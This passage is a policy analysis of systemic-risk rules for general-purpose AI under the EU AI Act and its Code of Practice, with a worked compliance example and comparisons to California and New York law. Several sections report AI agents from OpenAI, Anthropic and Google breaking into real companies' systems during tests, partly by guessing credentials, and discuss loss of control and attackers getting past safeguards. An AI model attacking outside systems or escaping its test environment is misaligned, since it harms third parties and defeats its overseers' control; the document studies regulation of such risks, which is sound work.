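- is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models,
- has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm (actual or "reasonably foreseeable") to fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety or society at large, and
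- can spread at scale across the value chain.

The phrase about high-impact capabilities causes the most trouble. Article 3(64) defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. But what does it mean for a risk to be "specific" to them? Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

1. The whole category of danger must be new. This would exclude nearly everything, since people can already misuse older models for cyberattacks and disinformation.
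2. The level of danger must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in the others.
3. The danger only has to come from something that the most advanced models can do, even if older models can do it too. This would include ordinary text and image generation, and so most of the harms that people complain about.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. The second reading matches the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

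The second reading selects dangers by how much the newest models add to them, so it oddly excludes a large danger that older models already posed to the same degree. Suppose analysts could score dangers from 0 to 100. Older and newer models both score 60 for spreading convincing medical falsehoods. For help with a biological weapon, older models score 2 and the newest score 20. Only the weapon danger would then be specific to advanced models, although its score is a third of the other's.

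The market condition probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. On a narrow reading, a flood of false stories before an election would count as a systemic risk only if it also had economic effects. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading, in which the EU market covers the legal rules that constitute it, including fundamental rights. They also point out that the DSA has the same legal basis but no such condition, so lawmakers could have left it out.

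"Reasonably foreseeable" means that a regulator doesn't have to wait for damage, although the phrase gives little help with effects that nobody could foresee.

The value chain runs from the developer through the firms that build on its model to the final customers, so this condition covers faults that pass from one model into many products. This part of the definition most resembles systemic risk in finance. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread as vertical, from a model into the products built on it, whereas the DSA mostly deals with horizontal spread among the users of one platform.

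### Which models does the Act cover?

Regulators would struggle to apply these phrases to every new model, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the speed of the computer.

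As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per adjustable number for every fragment of text (usually a word or part of one). A network of 100 billion adjustable numbers that trains on 16 trillion fragments needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion fragments, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The extra trillion fragments are unlikely to make the model suddenly dangerous, but the threshold is useful because developers know early how much computation they will use. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that developers have to plan and allocate computing power before training starts. A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market, must therefore notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it.

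Under Article 52, a provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that the burden of proof lies with the provider. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the conditions, so prolonging the dispute doesn't help the provider. This is a limited version of the reversed burden of proof that defenders of strong precaution want, because a provider that fails to meet it faces extra duties rather than a ban.

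It is less clear what counts as a good argument that a model doesn't pose systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues think a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards shouldn't qualify as systemic, because it wouldn't pose that risk in practice. But under the guidelines, providers are expected to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That seems to leave little room for a provider whose model has dangerous capabilities but strong safeguards. The stricter approach is also safer, since attackers sometimes get past safeguards, and anyone with a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards.

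The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which begin with the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the quality or size of the training data and the computing power. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, adds others from the same annex, including the model's autonomy and its reach. One benchmark for reach is 10,000 registered business users. Carey complains that the annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion has.

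### Has the threshold changed?

Lawmakers expected the threshold to change, so Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without a new act of parliament. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), assembled outside experts who wrote six reports on how to categorise models. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

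In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on press reports of an internal note. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus package, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026.

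The delay matters because the definition changes as models advance but the numerical threshold stays fixed, so the threshold is starting to cover models that are large but not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the category as the most advanced models of the time, which came from "a handful of companies". Carey counts around 25 models above the threshold in 2025, and Bertuzzi expected tens more to pass it within months of his April article.

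Raising the threshold would fix that but create a different problem. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and Carey notes that they can also shift computation from training to use by letting a model work longer on each answer. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may therefore do what only a much larger one could do in 2023. The threshold should go up if the aim is to cover the most advanced models, but there is a case for lowering it if the aim is to cover any model that reaches a fixed level of danger. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first aim, though a dangerous ability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it.

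### Four risks in the Code of Practice

The threshold selects models without identifying any danger. The dangers are in the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for providers, which specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

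The Code also has a longer list of possible risks, in five groups that follow the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Providers must consider all five groups when they look for further systemic risks. Under the Code, a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or reach, develops quickly, has effects that compound, causes damage that is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate harm.

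The last three or four of these characteristics are reasons to act early. A regulator can wait for evidence if a harm develops slowly and people can undo it, but there is no time to collect evidence on a computer worm that spreads in an hour.

The evidence for the four risks is uneven. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a possible future danger, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* on the Swiss news site cash.ch. Guarding against cyberattacks is therefore already partly prevention, while the Code's treatment of biological weapons is still mostly precaution.

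### Deaths and dollars

California and New York use numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 of 2025 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

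California applies its rules to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. South Korea also uses 10²⁶ for the safety duties under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in EU law. The paper surveys twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and three-quarters of the binding instruments it covers don't define general-purpose AI.

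A damage threshold is easy to understand, and a court can count the dead after a disaster, but before release a developer has to judge whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. Suppose hospitals rely on a model that gives slightly wrong advice about doses, and one patient dies in each of 60 hospitals over a year. More people have died than the Californian figure requires, but in 60 separate incidents, and the model didn't attack anyone. The EU's definition has no such restriction, so it could cover these deaths if the danger were specific to the most advanced models.

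### Harms outside the definition

Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition of systemic risk is far too narrow. From older work on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems, they derive four criteria that don't depend on how advanced a model is. These are the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread in ways people can't fully predict.

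They then describe four levels at which systemic harm can arise:

| Level | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many organisations depend on it, so one fault appears everywhere | The same bias in hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Similar models fail together or react to each other | Trading systems that all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what the model produces | Sexual images of real people without their consent, made by the model Grok and spread on X |
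| Model and institution | An authority builds the model into its decisions | Police software that keeps sending officers to the same districts |

The AI Act works best at the first level. At the second, each trading model might pass every test alone and be dangerous only in combination with others. No single provider could find this danger, because it can't test its competitors' customers. This serious gap is the one that most resembles a banking crisis, where supervisors learned to look at the connections between banks as well as at each bank's accounts.

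False statements, which the field calls hallucinations, are the hardest case for the Act. In a study of two older models that Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 produced them 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 29 per cent of the time. If better models make fewer false statements, the risk is hardly specific to the best ones. It might still count as systemic if people believe a polished model more readily. For example, if users acted on 10 per cent of GPT-3.5's false statements and 20 per cent of GPT-4's, 1,000 answers from each would lead to 40 mistaken actions with GPT-3.5 and 58 with GPT-4. The definition might then apply, because the more accurate model would lead to more mistakes by users. Hacker and colleagues call this route narrow, and it depends on facts about users that tests of the model alone don't measure.

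They also warn that the definition creates a "moving target", since an older model may stop counting as advanced when newer ones appear, even though it is exactly as dangerous as before. The fixed threshold limits this problem in practice. A model above 10²⁵ operations keeps its classification however many better ones arrive, unless its provider successfully contests it or the Commission raises the threshold. The Commission can also designate models by impact, which gives it some way to reach a less advanced model that is very widely used. It would still have to explain how the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so the two articles don't fit together well.

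The Act may also fail to cover models that are never released. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Yet Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The two-week notice shows that the Act can apply during training when a provider plans a release. But a company that keeps a model for internal use could argue that it has not put the model on the market, even if the model attacks somebody else's computers.

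### Who decides what counts?

Carey objects more to the Act's uncertainty than to its scope, arguing that it makes scientific uncertainty a permanent part of the law. Companies can't form stable expectations around a threshold that the Commission can revise whenever technology changes, and the number doesn't indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent. He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape, but scientists later began to question whether removing the largest fish was wise.

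Carey's complaint is partly right. A provider can calculate its training operations to within a reasonable margin, so it can tell fairly well from the threshold whether the law applies. But the threshold doesn't show what the law is for, and when Carey wrote, the Code that lists the four risks was still in draft. The final Code addresses part of his complaint. The possibility of revision is also a drawback worth accepting, since the fishing rules would have been worse if nobody could change them.

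Carey's second argument is that the Act lets the companies that create systemic risks decide what counts as one. Providers helped draft the Code, alongside academics and civil society groups, and they carry out the assessments. He predicts that they will favour risks that engineers can measure. The four specified risks fit this prediction fairly well, since discrimination is in the Code's longer list but not among the four, as Hacker and colleagues also complain. Manipulation is an exception, because it is one of the four despite being hard to measure.

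In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework that tracked four dangers, including persuasion. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those thresholds are far higher than California's, which are 50 people and $1 billion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies instead. In May 2026 it published a new framework to meet Californian and EU requirements, and this one included a similar danger, "harmful manipulation". *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint published by Future of Being Human, recounts this history. The risk scholar Andrew Maynard rewrote the preprint from an AI model's draft.

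Maynard compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He concludes that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it doesn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage. He calls the risks that fail these filters "orphan risks". The four filters are his interpretation, because published documents don't show why a company made a choice. But the order of events at OpenAI is hard to explain by a change in the danger itself, and it counts against the strongest form of Carey's argument. The companies helped write the Code, yet it put back on the list a risk that one of them had removed. It did less for discrimination and other risks outside the four on its list.

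### The case for a narrow definition

The best defence of the narrow definition starts with the expense of the duties attached to it. A small firm may not be able to afford risk assessments and safety tests. Companies can also tell from a clear threshold whether the duties apply to them, and a regulator with limited staff can concentrate on the most likely sources of disaster. Hacker and colleagues accept all of these reasons.

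Their own criteria show the danger of a broader definition. They classify discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage as systemic, but not an isolated error, even one as serious as ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered children. But almost any defect in a model can meet the criteria once enough people use it, and the reasoning they apply to environmental damage would make cement a systemic risk too. If most large harms count as systemic, the term no longer helps regulators decide where to look first.

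Apart from cost, another reason to treat the newest models differently is that they have no record of use. Researchers can study several years of use of older models, count the complaints and write preventive rules for the harms they find. With the newest models, people know least about the worst effects, so a precautionary duty is most useful there. Older models aren't necessarily safe, but ordinary rules on hiring software, medical devices or platforms may suit them better.

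Those ordinary rules leave gaps, however. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit but exclude many everyday chatbots. The DSA covers falsehoods only on the largest platforms and search engines. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the question of which companies must address it, which the Act combines. The law could treat any widely used model as a possible source of systemic risk and still reserve the heaviest duties for providers above a threshold. Small firms would be no worse off. The main change would be that providers the Act already covers would have to assess large-scale falsehoods and discrimination, even if older models cause as much of both.

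## What must developers do under EU law?

A company whose model falls under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk has four duties that other providers of general-purpose models don't have. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, it must

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it in tests,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use,
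- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks.

Article 55 requires a provider to "mitigate" systemic risks, which is less than eliminating them, but doesn't specify how much residual risk is allowed or how many tests are enough. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. Until there is a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), a provider may rely on a code to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has the same four duties, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

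### What signing the Code means

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing gives a company more legal certainty, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states at the outset that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

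The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had signed nothing by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the Commission's list. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few signatories that have models with systemic risk.

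### One model through the procedure

Suppose an invented company called Halden has signed the Code and is training H3, its first model above the AI Act's computing threshold. Halden notifies the Commission. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, its management must approve a Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how the company will judge and reduce systemic risks. The framework has to include

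- the acceptance criteria, usually a ladder of "risk tiers",
- the safeguards that Halden will need at each tier,
- the points during training and use at which it will run quick tests,
- the people responsible for each part of the process, and
- a forecast of when Halden will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

Halden gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the document within five business days of approving it. A developer can help meet the rules on responsibility by having the risks monitored by a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development, and so has less reason to want a quick release.

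Halden then identifies the risks of H3. It goes through the Code's five broad groups and decides which possible harms are systemic. It must also include the four specified risks, even if it thinks H3 poses none of them.

Halden writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario for cyberattacks, criminals with little technical skill might use H3 to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. In another, H3 might attack an outside company during one of Halden's own tests. Halden collects evidence that doesn't depend on H3, such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts, and uses it to design tests. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that testers may find unexpected behaviour.

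For the hospital scenario, Halden's staff build 100 simulated company networks and let H3 try to take over each one without human help. H3 succeeds in 17 of them.

Halden must next model how such an attack could unfold and estimate its probability and severity. Under the Code, it can give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or in figures, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of a given amount of damage. Allowing words suits a danger that is uncertain in the strict sense, because Halden doesn't have to invent a probability. But an estimate in words is hard to check, because Halden can still maintain that "unlikely" was correct even if a large attack happens the following year.

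### A result close to the threshold

Suppose Halden's framework puts a model in the second cyber tier if it can take over at least 20 of the 100 networks. H3 took over 17. If only the number mattered, Halden could leave H3 in the first tier and release it with ordinary safeguards.

The Code doesn't allow this, because Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out its full ability, and that users get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't give a figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk.

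For H3, chance alone is a good reason for a margin. A model that takes control of 17 of 100 networks could easily have a true success rate anywhere between about 11 and 26 per cent. With 400 networks and the same success rate, the range would still be about 14 to 21 per cent, which includes the threshold. Testing on more networks wouldn't help if Halden's staff were bad at getting the best out of the model. If outside specialists with better tools had once got a quarter more successes from Halden's previous model than its own staff did, the same improvement would take H3 from 17 to about 21 per cent.

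Halden has set its margin at five networks, so it treats any model that takes over at least 15 networks as if it had reached the second tier. H3 therefore needs the safeguards for that tier. Halden trains H3 to refuse requests for attacks, adds a filter that checks requests and answers, and gives only vetted security firms access to the most dangerous functions.

It then has to repeat the assessment with these safeguards in place. Suppose the framework requires them to stop at least 98 per cent of the attempts by hired attackers. In the first round they stop 470 of 500, or 94 per cent, so Halden may not release H3. It improves the filter, the attackers try again with new methods, and this time only two of 500 attempts succeed. Halden can now conclude that the risk is acceptable, if it has also left a sensible margin for attackers who are cleverer than the ones it hired. (It couldn't rely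 on the filter if it wanted to publish H3's weights.)

Halden must also prevent theft of the weights. The Code describes the outside criminals Halden should prepare for as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation. A model is exempt from these security rules if a more capable one is already free to download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

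### Reporting and monitoring

Halden explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on Halden's summaries.

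Halden sends the AI Office this report by the day it releases H3. If the AI Office thinks Halden is acting in good faith, Halden can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it first sends a shorter one with its reasons. Halden therefore doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release H3. This is the biggest difference between the Code and the rules for drugs, where a regulator examines the evidence before patients can buy the product.

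After release, Halden has to keep watching. It must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It updates the report when something important changes, for instance when H3 gets new tools, and in any case every six months while H3 is among its most capable models, with a few exceptions. If H3 contributes to a serious incident, or Halden has good reason to suspect that it did, the deadlines for a first report run from the day Halden learns of the model's involvement:

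| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

If H3 counts as a "safe reference model", Halden can skip parts of this work, such as giving outside evaluators free access, for a later model that scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and raises no new scenarios. But a model can also qualify as a reference because it was on the market before the Code's publication, even if nobody took it through the full procedure. Halden must know that older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but a lack of evidence against the model is not very reassuring if few people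 have tested it.

### Where precaution enters

In recital (g) of the Code, the signatories recognise the important role of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Such recognition is unusual in EU digital rules, but the only practical consequence stated in the recital is that signatories should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks.

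That can still matter. Suppose Halden gave the same test to its two previous models. The first, finished a year before H3, took over 4 networks, and the second, finished six months before H3, took over 8. The score has roughly doubled every six months. If this continues, Halden will have a model that reaches 20 about six weeks after H3. Halden must anticipate this and start on the second tier's safeguards now, rather than wait until a model reaches that tier. Extrapolation can mislead, because three scores are weak evidence of a trend and a score out of 100 can't keep doubling.

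The rule on when a signatory may proceed is more precautionary than the recital. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the evidence is inconclusive, Halden hasn't made that determination, so it must stop, add safeguards or restrict access until it can. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, though only up to a stated level of safety.

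The Code differs in one large way from the reversed burden that defenders of strong precaution have in mind, where someone other than the proponent judges whether the burden has been met. Under the Code, Halden sets the level, produces the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Measure 4.2 comes close to this view, but it depends on the company admitting the danger.

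### What can the AI Office do about weak criteria?

A competitor of Halden might have a model with the same score of 17 but a framework that starts the second tier at 40 networks and uses a margin of five. The competitor could release its model without the extra safeguards, and both companies would have followed the steps of the Code.

The Code does require the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be higher than the model has reached. The company must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must use tiers rather than a vaguer test. The AI Office can therefore reject a threshold of 40 if the competitor has no good argument for it. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, so the Office can also argue under Article 55 that the company has not mitigated the risk at all.

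The Commission has considerable formal powers to do this. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can demand documents under Article 91 and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it can also require corrective steps, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can restrict a model's access to the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, so if Halden's turnover is 4 billion euros, it risks a fine of up to 120 million.

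Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that providers' wide discretion and industry's part in writing standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). They also doubt that governments have the technical expertise to supervise such systems. Staff numbers support their doubts. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The whole office had about 125 in October, for a law that also covers copyright and transparency, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The same report says the EU took months to test Anthropic's model Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen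 again. The right to evaluate a model is much less useful if officials get access only after it has been on sale for half a year.

However, common thresholds would have been hard to write into the Code in 2025. Nobody knew how many simulated networks a dangerous model takes over, and a bad number would have been bad for every company at once. Letting companies propose their own criteria also gives the AI Office the unredacted frameworks of all the signatories, which no company has. Officials can ask Halden's competitor why its threshold is 40 when Halden's is 20. If they do this regularly and are prepared to reject poor answers, the criteria could converge on something defensible. If they don't, the competitor will save money by being less careful, and Halden will be tempted to raise its own threshold.

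Outsiders can help only a little with this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary", and may remove sensitive commercial information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the complaint channels. The general complaints tool, which is open to everyone, excludes breaches of Article 55. A company that builds on another provider's model can complain to the Commission about such a breach, and employees and contractors can report one anonymously through a whistleblower tool. This tool may be the most useful channel, because only insiders are likely to know, for example, that a developer reduced a safety margin the week before a release.

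### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for models already on the market.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days before enforcement of the EU's AI rules began, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays Reuters. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real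 companies, partly by guessing credentials.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In one set, it asked providers about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. These requests are legally binding, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

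In October the Commission confirmed that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company by then.

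Investigations of large companies take time, so four months without a fine doesn't show that the powers are weak. Edwin Weijdema of the software firm Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system until it complies might hurt a company more than a fine. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident, though the first incidents had already happened by then.

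### Does the law cover models that stay inside the company?

These attacks happened during tests, and it is disputed whether the Act applies to tests at all. The dispute arises because Article 3(63) excludes models still in research, development or prototyping from its definition of a general-purpose model. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that the Act's rules therefore generally don't cover internal research models or testing before release. He thinks the Digital Services Act helps little here, because it applies only to a limited extent to models that aren't part of a platform or search engine it regulates. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, have also complained that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

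Two texts support the opposite view. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the Code's signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development, before a model's release, as well as after it. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

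The word "development" doesn't settle the matter, however, because Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models and so doesn't cover a model that the definition excludes. The word would still have a purpose on Huijts's reading, because it would cover the further development of models that a company has already released. The Code can't close the gap either. It is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, so the Commission would probably struggle to fine a signatory for breaking a promise that goes further than the Act.

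It matters more what the company is doing with the model. Suppose Halden builds a successor, H4, and never sells it.

- If researchers run experiments on H4 and then delete it, the exclusion seems to fit, and Huijts is probably right.
- If Halden's engineers use H4 every day for a year to write the software that customers rely on, it is hard to call this research or prototyping. Andrš's warning is strongest here, although Halden could still argue that it never placed H4 on the market.
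- If an unreleased version of H3 attacks another company in a test after Halden has released H3 itself, the Commission has its best case. Halden is already the provider of a covered model, and the Code's definition of a "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards.

The Commission takes a broad view that doesn't depend on these distinctions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" against a provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official put it slightly differently, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

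The official's version is odd as a rule of prevention. If Halden has no duties until H4 escapes, it had no duty to prevent the escape, and it is unclear what it did wrong. The Act could still require Halden to report the attack and limit the damage, but those duties come too late to protect the company that H4 attacked. Bloomberg's sources describe a more promising approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach requires a duty to assess the risk beforehand, and Huijts doubts that companies have this duty for models they have not released.

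The exclusion for research is reasonable because developers have to experiment with models before anyone can know how dangerous they are, and having to complete the whole procedure before each experiment would stop a lot of useful work, including work on safety. But Article 55 requires providers to attack their models in tests, and the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened in tests of that general kind. It would be strange for the Act to require dangerous tests and ignore the danger of running them. A narrower duty would be enough for most of these cases, requiring a company to check, before it tests a model's ability to attack computers, that the model can't reach anyone else's. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's model had real internet access during testing because a testing partner had misconfigured the environment.

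## What do governments outside the European Union require?

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, covers the danger from models that a company uses only internally, which EU law may miss. In most other ways it is less strict than the EU's rules, since it mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks. A government can go further by requiring audits, making the developer prevent the harm, or taking the power to stop it, but binding examples become rarer as the duties become stricter.

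| What the developer faces | Laws | Proposals and promises |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of plans, tests and incidents | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | |
| Audits | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | White House accord (voluntary) |
| A duty to reduce or prevent harm | South Korea's AI Basic Act | California's SB 1047 (vetoed); British committee's proposal |
| An official power to stop it | China, for services offered to the public | British committee's proposal |

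### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, is based in California and trained its model H3 with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the law's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Halden.

Halden must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased model weights. When it releases H3, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would cover H4, the successor to H3 that Halden never sells.

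SB 53 lets Halden choose its own risk threshold but requires the company to follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Halden could raise the threshold for its second cyber tier from 20 simulated networks to 40, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's promises legally binding, but it doesn't limit the risk itself or prevent a company from promising little.

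*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design as a way to gather evidence for later laws, much like the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. Meanwhile, SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have much of the expertise. One contributor to the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is not a neutral observer, because he co-led the state policy report that first outlined the approach and has since joined Anthropic. But the report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

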